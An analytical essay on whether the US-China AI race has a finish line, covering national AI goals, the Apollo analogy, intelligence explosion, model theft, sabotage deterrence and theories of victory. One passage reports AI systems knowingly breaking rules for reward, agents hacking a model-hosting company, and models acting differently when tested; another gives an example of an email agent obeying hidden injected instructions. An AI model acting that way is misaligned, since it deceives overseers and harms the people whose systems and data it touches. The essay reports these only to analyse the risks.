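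Sceptics of an AGI race say the idea is largely American. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how policy circles in Washington came to believe, after ChatGPT's release, that AGI was close, would arrive suddenly and would give lasting dominance to whoever got there first. According to a commentary in The Wire China, American companies are racing each other and using "the spectre of Chinese AGI" as justification. In Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*, Kyle Chan contrasts the American "obsession" with AGI with Chinese companies' pursuit of efficiency, adoption and AI in physical machines.

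This history explains why Americans believe in the race, but it can't show that they are wrong about China, because an idea that originated in the United States may still be true of China. Finding out whether it is requires looking at what Chinese officials and companies do.

ChinaTalk's *An anon asks the question* presents that evidence as a debate between a believer and a sceptic. The believer cites a description of AI as the "strategic commanding height in great power competition" and points to AGI initiatives in Beijing, Anhui and Guangdong. The sceptic notes that the industry ministry put AGI in a funding round alongside the metaverse, humanoid robots and brain-computer interfaces. The round was for projects that aimed to build data centres with just 1,024 graphics chips by 2025, far fewer than American clusters had.

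The Jamestown Foundation (2025), an American research institute, argues that Beijing is combining adoption with the pursuit of AGI rather than choosing between them, and that it now regards general intelligence as "both attainable and necessary". The institute cites, among other evidence, a remark by Alibaba's chief executive, Wu Yongming, that AGI is a certainty and artificial superintelligence the ultimate goal. This remark is good evidence of what Alibaba wants but weaker evidence of what the Party wants, just as a speech by OpenAI's chief executive would be weak evidence of what the White House wants.

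China's official texts mention AGI only briefly. The Five-Year Plan has one clause on "exploring pathways towards general AI", after a list that includes AI agents and swarm intelligence. Chatham House says that Beijing, in its approach to global rules, resists the kind of AGI in which models train themselves and escape human control. Neither point rules out a secret programme, but a government that had made AGI its overriding goal would probably have told its own bureaucracy more clearly.

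The small data centres are harder to interpret than the sceptics suggest. China has been short of advanced chips, so a modest cluster could mean that officials did not want a large one or that they could not get enough chips to fill one. The Five-Year Plan includes feasibility studies for "ultra-large-scale" clusters. If chips became plentiful and the government still put most of them into factories and hospitals, the sceptics' case would be much stronger. The believers' case would be more convincing if the government instead gave most of the chips to a few laboratories to train ever larger models.

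On present evidence, Beijing is competing for leadership in AI and some Chinese companies are pursuing AGI, but the government has not publicly made reaching AGI first a national goal. If the US government declared victory as soon as an American company built AGI, it might therefore be declaring victory over a rival that was pursuing a different goal.

### Goals for countries behind the frontier

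Most governments cannot realistically expect to lead the frontier of AI. Many want AI sovereignty instead, which usually means being able to run the AI their country depends on without another country's permission. Sovereignty comes in degrees. A French hospital that runs an open-weight model on a server in Lyon can keep using it if a foreign company cuts off service, but the hospital will still need foreign chips when the server wears out. Since no country owns the whole AI stack, a government that adopts this goal should say which suppliers it wants to be able to do without, and for how long.

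The European Union measures capacity and adoption. In its AI Continent Action Plan of April 2025, the European Commission aimed to at least triple the EU's data-centre capacity within five to seven years. It also wants up to five "gigafactories", each with about 100,000 advanced AI chips. An older EU target is for 75% of companies to use cloud computing, big data or AI by 2030, so a company that uses cloud services but no AI counts towards it.

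When the United Kingdom adopted the AI Opportunities Action Plan in January 2025, the government committed to expanding the public computing power available to AI researchers at least twentyfold by 2030. Because the target is a multiple of what Britain already had, the country could meet it even if its share of the world's compute fell. The government also wants British companies to make AI as well as buy it.

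India set out to give its researchers and start-ups cheap access to chips. Under the IndiaAI Mission, which the cabinet approved in March 2024 with a budget of about 10,372 crore rupees (roughly $1.25 billion), the government planned to provide at least 10,000 graphics processors. By the end of 2025 it reported more than 38,000, nearly four times its target. Most of these were designed abroad, so the added compute did little to reduce India's dependence on foreign technology.

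South Korea's President Lee Jae-myung has promised to make the country one of the world's top three AI powers, which leaves open whose ranking counts. The government has set a more precise target for the teams competing in its programme for home-grown models, which is to reach 95% of the performance of leading foreign models. As those models improve, a Korean team has to keep improving to stay at 95%.

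The United Arab Emirates has said since 2017 that it wants to be a world leader in AI by 2031. Abu Dhabi, its largest emirate, aims to use AI throughout its government and automate all government processes by 2027. The country is also building a very large data-centre campus with American partners. The campus will add a great deal of compute but will leave the country dependent on US permission to import the chips.

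### When two countries can both succeed

Americans tend to judge every country's progress in AI by their own standards. A writer in the journal American Affairs lists these standards as scores on frontier tests, the scale of data centres and the time left until AGI, and complains that Americans rarely compare themselves with China on the things China emphasises. The Chinese could make the same mistake if they looked at an American factory without robots and concluded that the United States was losing.

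Suppose that in 2030 American companies have the best models, AI agents and devices have reached 95% penetration in China, and Britain has increased its research compute twentyfold. All three governments could truthfully say they had met one of their own goals, and none of these successes requires another country to fail.

Goals about position, by contrast, can conflict. South Korea aims to be in the top three, but if the United States and China keep the first two places, only one other country can join them. China cannot become the world's primary centre of AI innovation while the United States keeps the global dominance that Trump ordered. Self-reliance can also conflict with other countries' goals. Every Chinese data centre that replaces Nvidia's chips with Huawei's brings Beijing closer to independence and makes it slightly harder for the United States to reach the 80% share of the world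 market that David Sacks said would count as an American win.

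## Deciding whether the race has a finish line

America's AI Action Plan compares the AI race to the space race. The Moon race had a finish line, which the White House chose after looking for one that the United States could reach first.

### Kennedy's search for a race he could win

On 12 April 1961 the Soviet cosmonaut Yuri Gagarin became the first person to orbit the Earth. Eight days later President John F. Kennedy sent his vice president, Lyndon Johnson, a page of questions. In *Memorandum for Vice President*, Kennedy (1961) asked whether the United States could beat the Soviets with a laboratory in space, a trip around the Moon or a landing on it, and whether any other programme promised "dramatic results in which we could win".

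Whether America could win a space contest depended on how much of a head start the Soviets had in it. The rocket engineer Wernher von Braun noted that they already had a rocket able to put 14,000 pounds into orbit, which suggested they would be hard to beat in any contest close to Earth (*Wernher von Braun to the Vice President of the United States*, 1961). But NASA's deputy administrator, Hugh Dryden, doubted that the Soviets were far ahead in the work needed for a Moon landing, and gave 1967 as a possible date (*Discussion Notes by the Deputy Administrator*). Vice President Johnson told Kennedy that a landing by 1966 or 1967 was the first dramatic project in which America could win (*Evaluation of Space Program*, 1961).

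Kennedy's goal was to land a man on the Moon and bring him home safely before the decade was out. He asked Congress for the money on 25 May, according to DPLA's *International Politics*, a set of documents from an American digital library. Apollo 11 landed on 20 July 1969 (JFK Library, 2020). The goal named an event and a deadline, so anyone with a television could judge whether NASA had met it.

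Kennedy was franker in private about the purpose of the landing. NASA's *A Historic Meeting on Spaceflight* describes a White House meeting in November 1962 at which he told NASA's administrator, James Webb, that the Soviet Union had made space "a test of the system" and added, "I'm not that interested in space." Webb wanted a broader goal, which they called preeminence in space. He feared that if Apollo took all its resources, NASA would neglect projects such as the Centaur rocket, from which its engineers were learning to handle the liquid hydrogen that Apollo would need. Webb made his case in a letter nine days later, and "preeminence in space" became the agency's watchword, according to NASA (1962).

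Kennedy's goal, a Moon landing by a set date, could be finished, unlike Webb's goal of holding a leading position in space. But a finish line may not be worth much if a country picks it because it can get there first. In a September 1963 recording released by the JFK Library (2011), Kennedy worried that the landing would "look like a stunt" without a military use. He also faced less competition than he thought. According to NASA, in late 1962 the Soviets had not yet committed to landing on the Moon and did not believe the Americans were serious about it.

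### The case that AI has a finish line

In *Beyond the Space Race*, Max Scott doubts that AI has any equivalent of the Moon landing. He argues that AI improves continuously and that researchers can't agree on what would count as AGI. This is a good objection to making AGI the finish line.

A better candidate for the finish line is a decisive strategic advantage, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* as a lead large enough for "complete world domination". A country with that much power could stop its rivals from catching up, which would end the race whatever people called the technology. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) think it is hard to see what else could end an AI race. They point out that countries compare their GDPs without being in a GDP race.

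The argument that AI will produce such an advantage has four steps:

1. AI systems take over the work of AI research.
2. The better systems that result do the research faster still, so progress compounds.
3. The country that gets there first pulls away, and its small lead becomes a large one.
4. It turns the large lead into dominance before its rivals can respond.

Researchers call the process in the second step recursive self-improvement, and a very fast version of it an intelligence explosion. If all four steps hold, a country a few months late could lose everything, which is why the argument has persuaded people to race.

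The first step requires AI to do nearly all of the research, because whatever people still do will limit the pace. Suppose a laboratory spends half its time writing code and the other half choosing what to try and waiting for experiments to run. If AI writes all the code instantly, the laboratory works twice as fast, and no further improvement in coding can make it faster.

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, think the early stages of an intelligence explosion are arguably already visible, because AI coding agents are now crucial to AI engineering. They cite PostTrainBench, a 2026 test of whether AI agents can automate post-training, the stage at which developers refine a model after its initial training. The spread of coding agents is decent evidence that AI speeds up AI research, but much weaker evidence that the speedup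 compounds, because the laboratory in the example also speeds up when it adopts coding agents but then stops accelerating.

Progress compounds only if each improvement makes the next one come sooner, even though the remaining problems get harder. Better evidence of compounding would be several generations of models arriving at ever shorter intervals without a matching increase in chips, staff or money. The condition about money matters because, as Rendall and colleagues note, better AI attracts more investment, which would speed up progress by itself.

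Expert opinion leans slightly towards the second step. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI experts, more than half thought that once AI outperformed people at most tasks, there was at least an even chance that technology would advance over ten times faster within five years. But Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite an argument by Miles Brundage and Grace Werner that extra computing power and data bring diminishing returns. More efficient algorithms could offset this for a while by letting a laboratory train a better model on the chips it already has, though nobody knows how soon those gains would run out.

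The third step requires more than ordinary compounding, which leaves the follower no further behind. Suppose that one number could measure capability, and that the follower repeats the leader's progress six months later. If capability doubles every six months, the leader will always be twice as capable as the follower. For that ratio to keep growing, each doubling has to be quicker than the last. If the doublings take six months, then four, then three, then two, the leader will have doubled four times after fifteen months, while the follower will still be on its second doubling. The leader will then be nearly five times as capable.

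The lead in that example stays at six months. An official who measured it in months, as Sacks and Bessent did, would see no change while the gap in capability more than doubled.

Even a fivefold gap might not be decisive. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suggest that dominance may require a very wide gap, such as having AI at level 30 while the rival's is at level 15. If so, being first to each level would not by itself bring victory. People who favour racing tend to assume instead that AI will reach some level that beats everything below it.

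The leader would also have to overcome nuclear weapons. In the collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist James Fearon argues that even AGI would not make a first strike reliable against a well-prepared nuclear power. The defender can use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably and disconnect its command systems from outside networks, and the attacker can never rehearse the whole operation. If he is right, a country could become vastly richer than its rival and still not dare to invade it.

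Rendall and colleagues reply that people guessing whether a superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power may be like gorillas guessing how humans might defeat them. That is a fair reason not to rule out a decisive strategic advantage, but it gives little support for planning on one, because nobody can say how large a lead would be enough.

### Copying and theft

The third step assumes that the follower has to repeat the leader's research, but the follower could instead steal the trained model, which is a large file of numbers that a spy could copy. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum refer to a five-level security scale whose top level requires withstanding the highest-priority operations of the best-resourced states. They report that AI companies generally rate at two or three, and they expect that reaching four or five would take more than a few months of quick fixes. The follower can also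 close part of the gap legally or semi-legally by distillation, which means training its own model on the leader's outputs.

In the earlier example, a thief who copied the leader's model in month fifteen would immediately erase a nearly fivefold gap. Oscar Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* notes that China might still be unable to compete after such a theft, because it has less compute to run and improve the models. AI may also help companies find and fix their own security flaws. But a country that wants a decisive lead has to keep its models secret throughout the intelligence explosion, when they would be most worth stealing.

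### Sabotage and war

A rival that can't steal the leader's model might try to sabotage it. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued that any great power would try to stop another from building superintelligence. It would hack the other side's data centres, and might bomb them if hacking failed. They called the resulting standoff mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. Schmidt's commission had told the United States in 2021 to win the technology competition, but by 2025 he was arguing that rivals would not let anyone win it outright.

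Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, breaks the argument into three claims and gives his own odds for each.

| Claim | Delaney's odds |
|---|---|
| China expects near-total loss of power if the United States alone has superintelligence | about 70% |
| If so, China's attacks delay American AI by at least six months | about 60% |
| If so, the United States backs down rather than risk a world war | about 60% |

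Multiplying the three probabilities gives about 25% for the whole chain. The same figures imply a chance of about 17% (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4) that China attacks effectively and the United States does not back down, which might start a war. These are one analyst's guesses, but someone who accepts them can think deterrence by sabotage will probably not work and still consider the attempt very dangerous.

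Critics of MAIM doubt that it could last. The United States could add chips gradually, so that China never saw a clear moment to act. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that better algorithms and chips would eventually let a developer do without giant data centres, which would leave less to attack. If the leader also protected its systems against hacking, its rival could threaten only missile strikes. They conclude that deterrence might gain time but could also lead to nuclear escalation, and they leave open whether governments should try it.

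Rendall and colleagues think many politicians are likely to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, which would also make a preventive war less likely. But they point out that the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, says a false belief could be enough to start a war. A government that wrongly thought its rival was about to neutralise its nuclear weapons would have the same reason to strike as one that was right.

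This is a serious problem for the fourth step, in which the leader wins before its rivals respond. Rivals have more reason to attack as the leader appears to get closer to a decisive advantage. Protecting the lead can make this worse. Delaney observes that people who favour MAIM over an American race might want American companies to stop short of the highest level of cybersecurity, so that China could see what they were doing and sabotage it without missiles, while a government worried about theft would want the highest level.

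### Whether the winner stays in control

A country has a decisive strategic advantage only if it controls the AI that provides it. Developers do not yet know how to make a system far more capable than people do what its developers intend, a problem researchers call alignment. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that racing makes this problem harder to solve. If racing doubles the speed of development, safety researchers have half as long to study each generation of models before the next replaces it.

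Today's AI systems already give some grounds for concern. Rendall and colleagues write that AI systems have knowingly broken rules in pursuit of reward, and cite investigations of the 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They add that leading models can often tell when they are being tested and sometimes change their behaviour. None of these systems was superintelligent, yet OpenAI, a leading American laboratory, failed to control its agents.

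Loss of control is the last of the three dangers in the paper's title, after losing the race and provoking a war. Of the three, it is the one that undermines the idea of a winner, because the first country to build a superintelligence it could not control would not have beaten its rivals. Two of the paper's three authors also wrote *Against racing to AGI*, so the agreement between the two papers is not independent confirmation.

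Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gave the best answer to this objection in 2024. He accepted that superintelligence was dangerous and argued that this was a reason to be well ahead. He wrote that the United States could "cash in" part of a "healthy lead" to get safety right. A country that is six months ahead can stop for four months to fix a dangerous model and still be first, while one that is a week ahead has to choose between safety and winning. Supporters of racing add that safety researchers need to study the most advanced models, so slowing the development of those models would slow safety research too.

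Rendall and colleagues reply that the plan assumes China will not attack first, and that an American monopoly on superintelligence could help a dictator at home. They also doubt that the Trump administration cares enough about alignment to use any of its lead for it. This last reply seems to me the strongest if it is broadened to say that a lead improves safety only if the government holding it is willing to use it for that purpose. Sacks opposed strict regulation at every size of lead he cited, and an official who thinks that every month counts will not give up any time for safety, however large the lead becomes.

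### If the rival races anyway

Much of the case for racing depends on the belief that the other side will race regardless. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum model the choice as a game between two countries and revise the payoffs as their argument proceeds. The table shows one country's payoffs, where higher numbers are better.

| Outcome for one country | The case for racing | After adding the dangers of a race | After doubting a decisive advantage | After adding gains from cooperation |
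|---|---|---|---|---|
| It races alone | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Neither races | 3 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Only the rival races | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first version is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country does better by racing no matter what its rival does, although both would be better off if neither raced. In the last version, each country prefers to hold back if it expects the other to do the same, so the problem is whether they trust each other.

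In the third version, racing is as good as restraint if the rival holds back and better if the rival races, so a cautious government would still race. Only the added benefit of cooperation, which raises the payoff for mutual restraint from 3 to 5, changes that. With the final numbers, restraint is the better bet as long as the chance that the rival races is below two in three. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn against reading much into the numbers beyond their order, so the threshold is only an illustration, but it shows how much the choice depends on what each side expects the other to do.

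They decline to say what a country should do if it is certain that its rival will race. In their table it should race too, because its payoff is 1 if it races and 0 if it holds back. But they note that extinction could be far worse than domination by an adversary. If a race between two countries carried a high enough risk of extinction, the payoff when both race would fall below zero, and a country would do better to hold back even if its rival was sure to race. People who agree about everything else can therefore disagree about racing if they differ on which disaster is worse.

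Certainty that China will race is hard to justify on the public evidence, since Beijing has not made reaching AGI first a national goal. Rendall and colleagues also cite Washington's loosening of its chip rules as a sign that the United States has not consistently acted as if it were in such a race. Both papers warn that American talk of a race could persuade China to start one.

In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Sarah Kreps gives a different reason for speed. She thinks the most dangerous period is the one before AGI, when governments know little about each other's progress and may miscalculate, so a faster and more transparent race could be safer. Brundage argues in the same collection that speed itself is the danger, because it leads companies and countries to cut corners. Kreps's proposal also depends on transparency, which is hard to expect from countries trying to protect a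 decisive lead from spies.

### A date to beat or a position to hold

If AI does have a finish line, a definition of success has to include more than finishing first. American astronauts could have won the moon race by landing one day before the Soviets, but a country seeking a decisive strategic advantage from AI would need a wide gap in capability, models that its rivals could not steal, control over its own systems and some way to avoid a war before it reached the finish line. Officials would do better to track how much AI research still depends on people and whether the intervals between model generations are shrinking, because they would learn little from the lead in months.

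If any of the four steps fails, the United States has a position to hold, as Webb wanted for NASA. It benefits for as long as it is ahead, and it can catch up if it falls behind. Losing a month of the lead then means losing roughly a month of those benefits. A government can weigh that loss against whatever it would gain by going slower, whereas the claim that no sacrifice is too great makes sense only if there is a finish line.

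Staying ahead has no natural end, though, so a government that adopts this goal has to say how large a lead it wants, how long it wants to keep it, and what it is willing to give up for it.

On the evidence so far, holding a position is a better default goal than reaching a finish line. The finish-line argument holds only if all four of its steps do, and someone who gave each step an 80% chance, given the ones before it, would give the whole argument about 41%. Even a much smaller chance would be too serious to ignore, so a government could aim to hold a position and say in advance what would make it reconsider, such as three successive generations of models arriving at shrinking intervals with no increase in chips or staff. If that happened, it would have to decide whether to race for the finish or negotiate, as Kennedy tried to do when he twice proposed that the Americans and Soviets go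 to the Moon together.

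## Showing how a lead becomes an economic or military gain

A government that aims to hold a position in AI still has to show what it gains from that position. Writing for CSET in September 2026, Andrew Lohn argues that officials should aim for larger victories, such as in the economy or in war, and treat AI as a means of achieving them.

### From a model to a victory

Lohn describes a chain from developing AI, to deploying it, to gaining a specific competitive advantage, to winning. Any step can fail to lead to the next. Talk of an AI race usually covers only development and deployment.

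Developing a capability first gives little advantage if the rival soon has it too. The Modern War Institute at West Point argues that the main ideas behind AI cross borders quickly through published papers, open models and researchers who change jobs. Having an idea first then matters less than having the compute, people and organisation to use it. A rival can also copy the finished product. In *The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away*, Elbaum (2026) warns that adversaries can learn from the publicly released models on which the Pentagon's systems depend, without breaking into those systems.

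Lawfare goes further, saying that racing ahead often speeds up competitors. That is plausible for models sold to the public, which anyone can query millions of times. A developer can protect a model by keeping it private, but then few people can use it.

Deployment is slow, especially in armed forces, but it can erase a country's lead only if that country deploys more slowly than its rival. If the American and Chinese armies both need three years to put a new model to work, the one that starts six months earlier will also finish six months earlier. But if the Americans start six months earlier and need three years while the Chinese need two, the Chinese will finish first by six months. The years that armed forces take to absorb AI therefore don't quite justify the claim in The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model* that a lead of a few months is "effectively meaningless"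 militarily. Officials who track only the models will not notice a difference in deployment speed.

Part of that speed depends on data. Goldman and Grossman (2026) argue in *From Data to Victory* that militaries are running "the wrong race" by hurrying to deploy AI, and should instead compete at collecting and processing data, building good models from it and getting those models into military systems. Even an excellent model will struggle to recognise enemy vehicles if the army has no recent pictures of them.

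Even an advantage in daily use may not produce the gain someone wanted. Suppose an American insurer uses the newest model to settle claims at half the usual cost. It makes a large profit until its competitors buy the same model a month later and they all cut their prices. A government that wanted cheaper insurance has met its goal, but the insurer has lost its extra profit.

The company that sells the model may not keep its profits either. Lawfare notes that AI products have few network effects, meaning a service doesn't become much more useful to each customer as others join. The first company to enter the market therefore has trouble holding on to it.

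### How large an advantage AI gives

Lohn grades the advantage that AI provides in a particular use as decisive, substantial, negligible or counterproductive. AI has too many uses to grade them all, so he considers eight types of competitive advantage, with illustrations from game theory, athletics, chess, cybersecurity and finance. Four simple cases, which are not his, show how far apart the grades are:

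- **Decisive.** A chess program on an ordinary phone will beat the world champion, however well he prepares.
- **Substantial.** A strong poker program will win money over thousands of hands, but it can lose on any given evening because of the cards.
- **Negligible.** No computer can beat a careful child at noughts and crosses, because correct play by both sides always leads to a draw.
- **Counterproductive.** A company gives an AI agent access to all its email so that it can spot intruders. An intruder sends a message with hidden instructions, the agent follows them, and he gets the email too.

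The size of the advantage depends on the contest, the quality of the AI and what the opponent has. A chess program has a decisive advantage over a human champion, but if the champion may use a program that is six months older, most of the games will probably be draws. The United States and China will both have AI, but people who expect it to be decisive in war often picture an army with AI fighting one without it.

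Lohn expects AI to provide only a few decisive advantages, because adversaries will take countermeasures, AI superiority may be too small and brief to be decisive, and AI can't remove limits that have nothing to do with AI. For example, a model that designs a better missile in a week instead of a year will not help much in a war if the factory can make only ten missiles a month.

Countermeasures can also target the AI directly. *Adversarial artificial intelligence* (2026), a study by the research organisation RAND for the British Foreign Office, examines attacks that disrupt or manipulate military AI. The researchers expect such attacks to have worse consequences as armed forces rely more on AI. A country that leads in deployment may therefore have more to lose from them than one that trails.

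A claim that AI will give a country "an advantage" needs to name the activity in which the country would gain. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), an OpenAI paper that draws on interviews with senior national security leaders, divides the effects on national power into three areas: deterring enemies and projecting force, the resources on which power rests, and a state's ability to understand its situation and adapt. A country could gain a great deal in one area and very little in another.

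### Where AI may help in war

Some of the best available evidence on military advantages comes from a RAND study, *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Burdette, 2026). Burdette and colleagues divided warfare into four contests and examined how AI might change each one. They call their assessment preliminary, and much of it is expert judgement about hypothetical wars.

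AI may shift the military balance between quantity and quality towards quantity. It makes cheap uncrewed aircraft and boats more capable, so large numbers of them could do some of the work of a few expensive weapons. ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won* describes an example from a study in which a mathematical model from around the First World War predicts that 950 cheap drones would defeat a force of better ones.

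The model is presumably Lanchester's square law, in which a force's strength is the effectiveness of each machine multiplied by the square of the number of machines. The number is squared because a larger force both fires more shots and spreads the enemy's shots over more targets. If the side with the better drones has 100 and the other side has 950, or 9.5 times as many, each better drone would have to be about 90 times as effective as a cheap one to make the fight even, because 9.5 squared is about 90.

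The law assumes that every drone can fire at every enemy. It would not apply if the better drones could shoot from out of range or jam the whole swarm at once, and the RAND team expects expensive weapons to keep important roles. Still, the finding is a problem for a country whose lead is in models, because making thousands of drones takes factories and cheap parts, which China has plenty of, and steering them may not take the world's best AI.

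Neither side gains a clear edge from AI in the contest between hiding and finding. According to Homeland Security Newswire's summary of the study, AI will make armies better at finding targets by quickly combining what many sensors detect. But armies can also use AI to run elaborate deceptions with decoys and false signals. AI also doesn't seem to change how troops should be commanded. The RAND team still favours mission command, in which senior officers set the aim and junior ones decide how to achieve it.

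The researchers expect AI to help defenders most in cyber conflict. Attackers have had the advantage because they need only one way in, while defenders have to guard every system around the clock. AI could give defenders the scale and speed they lack. But the researchers expect this benefit in the long term, so defenders could fare badly for several years first. They also think attackers will always be able to get into some networks.

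The team also warns the Pentagon against planning on "an unassailable AI first-mover advantage". They advise it to assume its enemies will be sophisticated and adaptive, and to spend on advantages that will last.

### Theories of victory

The last step in Lohn's chain is a theory of victory, which explains how an advantage produces the wanted outcome despite the rival's efforts to prevent it. The idea comes from military planning. Roberts, who once oversaw nuclear and missile defence policy at the Pentagon, defines a theory of victory in *On Theories of Victory, Red and Blue* (2020) as "a plausible set of principles for overcoming an enemy". In the title, which borrows its colours from war games, Blue is the United States and its allies, and Red is Russia or China.

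He was responding to a 2018 commission's warning to Congress that the United States could lose its next war. He thought the problem was a lack of concepts more than a lack of weapons. Russian and Chinese planners had watched the United States crush Iraq's army in 1991 and studied its later wars. They then rewrote their strategies, reorganised their forces and built weapons to match. Their theory of victory was that Washington would give way if they harmed it and threatened worse.

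Roberts thought Americans had no equally coherent theory of their own. Without one, he wrote, they might lose, win in a way that led to another conflict, or have to choose between giving up important interests and escalating more than necessary.

His subject was war between nuclear powers, but the history is also useful for thinking about AI. In the 1990s, rivals of the United States responded to its military lead by looking for ways around it, and that lead was much clearer than the country's current lead of a few months in AI models.

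A theory of victory also has to identify when the rival will give up. In OODA Loop's *RAND Researchers Explore Scenarios for a U.S. Victory in a War*, RAND's strategists describe such a theory as a causal story that identifies the conditions under which an enemy will admit defeat and explains how to create them. Sacks's 80% test doesn't explain why China would stop competing for the market if American companies reached an 80% share.

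Lohn sorts the theories available for any use of AI into six categories, including cooperation, dominance and denial. NSI's *U.S. Military Theories of Victory*, which describes a talk by RAND strategists, lists their five theories for a war between the United States and China: dominance, denial, devaluing, brinkmanship and cost-imposition.

Cooperation succeeds if both sides end up better off, for example because they share a supply chain or avoid accidents that would hurt both. LawAI describes the bargain as giving up hope of lasting global dominance in return for a much smaller chance of being dominated. The rival can cheat by accepting the benefits while racing in secret.

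Game-theory models differ on whether that danger makes cooperation hopeless. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) finds that mutual cooperation gives the United States and China the most economic growth, but that each does better by sabotaging the other, so both end up doing it. Repeated play often makes cooperation easier in games of this kind because cheating can be punished later, but in Root's model it makes the competition worse. Conditions for cooperation appear only when he adds shared dangers, such as misuse of AI or loss of control over it. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, conclude that mutual restraint is the rational choice for each country. The disagreement is partly about how bad those shared dangers are, which game theory can't settle.

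**Dominance** succeeds if the stronger side can impose its will and the weaker side can do little to resist. Lohn says this has been the main approach to AI for both the US government and American companies. In war, it means leaving the enemy physically unable to fight on. According to NSI, it is the only one of RAND's five theories that doesn't rely on coercion, since the other four require the enemy to decide to stop. A lead that large would be close to a decisive strategic advantage, and a nuclear-armed rival could try to steal or sabotage the technology, or attack before the lead was complete.

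**Denial** succeeds if the rival fails to achieve its goals, so whoever adopts it has to specify those goals. That is easy for a war over Taiwan, because China would be trying to take the island. Heim, Burdette and Beauchamp-Mustafaga prefer denial in that case because it offers a good chance of success without too much risk of escalation (*Denial Is the Worst Except for All the Others*, 2024).

The answer is less clear in AI. Washington denies China advanced chips, but chips are only a means to China's goals, and China can respond by renting compute abroad, making its own chips or getting by with fewer. The Cipher Brief's *America's AI Strategy Is Fighting the Last War* argues that export controls have not reduced China's advantages in deploying AI and spreading it abroad. The controls may still have held Chinese models back, but nobody can observe what China would have built with more chips.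 They may be working if Washington's aim is to keep China from having the best models, but they probably aren't if its aim is to keep Chinese AI out of Indonesian offices.

Anthropic wants to use denial to secure dominance. It calls for tighter controls on Chinese laboratories' access to compute, action against distillation and faster adoption of AI in democracies. It hopes democracies would then have a commanding lead by 2028. The company would also gain commercially if its Chinese competitors were weaker.

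**Cost-imposition** succeeds if the rival decides that continuing would do it more harm than good. American hackers with a better AI model might disrupt Chinese ports until Beijing lifted a blockade of Taiwan. China could run the ports by hand or disrupt American ones in return. Heim and colleagues advise against cost-imposition in a war over Taiwan because it is hard to find targets in the "sweet spot", where the damage is painful enough to change Beijing's mind but not so painful that Beijing escalates.

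**Devaluing** means making the prize less attractive to a rival, and it succeeds if the rival decides the prize isn't worth the effort. Chinese developers may be doing this to American ones, intentionally or not. When they give away an open-weight model that is nearly as good as the best American model, the company that makes the American model can't charge as much for it. That company can respond by selling things the free model lacks, such as reliable service and technical support.

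**Brinkmanship** means threatening steps that could get out of hand, and it succeeds if the rival backs down before that happens. Mutual assured AI malfunction involves some brinkmanship, because sabotaging a data centre could start a war that neither side wants. The rival can defy the threat or make one of its own.

### A six-month lead in finding software flaws

AI models have become good at finding software flaws that let attackers break in, and a country that finds these flaws first can either fix them or use them. According to Noahpinion's *America is still beating China in the AI race*, cyberwarfare will matter less if AI lets defenders fix flaws before attackers reach them, but the balance of power could shift if the best model can break into anything that a weaker model defends.

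Suppose an American laboratory finishes a model in January that finds 1,000 serious flaws in software used in both the United States and China. If a Chinese laboratory finishes an equally good model in July, the American lead is six months.

The lead might already be shorter than that. According to Noahpinion, the Chinese company Z.ai said that its GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding and confirming software flaws, against 83.8% for Anthropic's restricted Mythos 5. Nobody had independently verified the results, and CyberGym is only one test. But Z.ai released GLM-5.3 openly, so if the score is right, both the Chinese government and criminals can use that ability.

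Even if the lead is real, the Americans still have to install the fixes. Suppose software companies fix 900 of the 1,000 flaws by the end of March. A hospital in Tucson installs 300 of the fixes by then, 800 by the end of June and all 900 by the end of the year. A nearby water company is willing to update the computers that run its pumps only once a year, in November. The table shows how many flaws would still be open when the Chinese model arrived, for leads of different lengths.

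| Chinese model arrives | American lead | Open at the hospital | Open at the water company |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | 3 months | 700 | 1,000 |
| July | 6 months | 200 | 1,000 |
| The following January | 12 months | 100 | 100 |

With a six-month American lead, the hospital closes four-fifths of its flaws in time, while the water company closes none. The water company may even be worse off than before, because attackers can compare the old and new versions of a program to work out which flaw was repaired. Someone with a weaker model could then break in during April, three months before the Chinese model exists.

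Even the hospital gains less than the table suggests, because an attacker needs only one way in. Suppose each open flaw independently has a 1% chance of leading to something important, such as patient records. With 1,000 open flaws, the attacker is almost certain to succeed. With 200, the chance is still about 87%, and the hospital would have to cut the number to about 20 to bring the chance below one in five. It might do better to keep backups and separate its important systems from the rest, neither of which requires a lead in AI.

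These figures suggest that, for this purpose, the United States would need a lead longer than the time the slowest essential users take to install software fixes. Washington could lengthen the lead by slowing China down, or get the same benefit by helping water companies update their computers twice a year.

American spies might prefer to keep the 1,000 flaws secret and use them against China. But then nobody would repair them, so the hospital and the water company would remain exposed, and in July the Chinese laboratory would find the same flaws. The spies' advantage is greatest between January and July, but a war over Taiwan might not start for years. They could leave hidden access in Chinese networks for later use, but this would work only if nobody found it. If they switched off the power in a Chinese city, engineers there could restore it, and the Chinese army could respond with missiles.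 Anyone counting that attack as a victory would have to explain why it would make Beijing give in.

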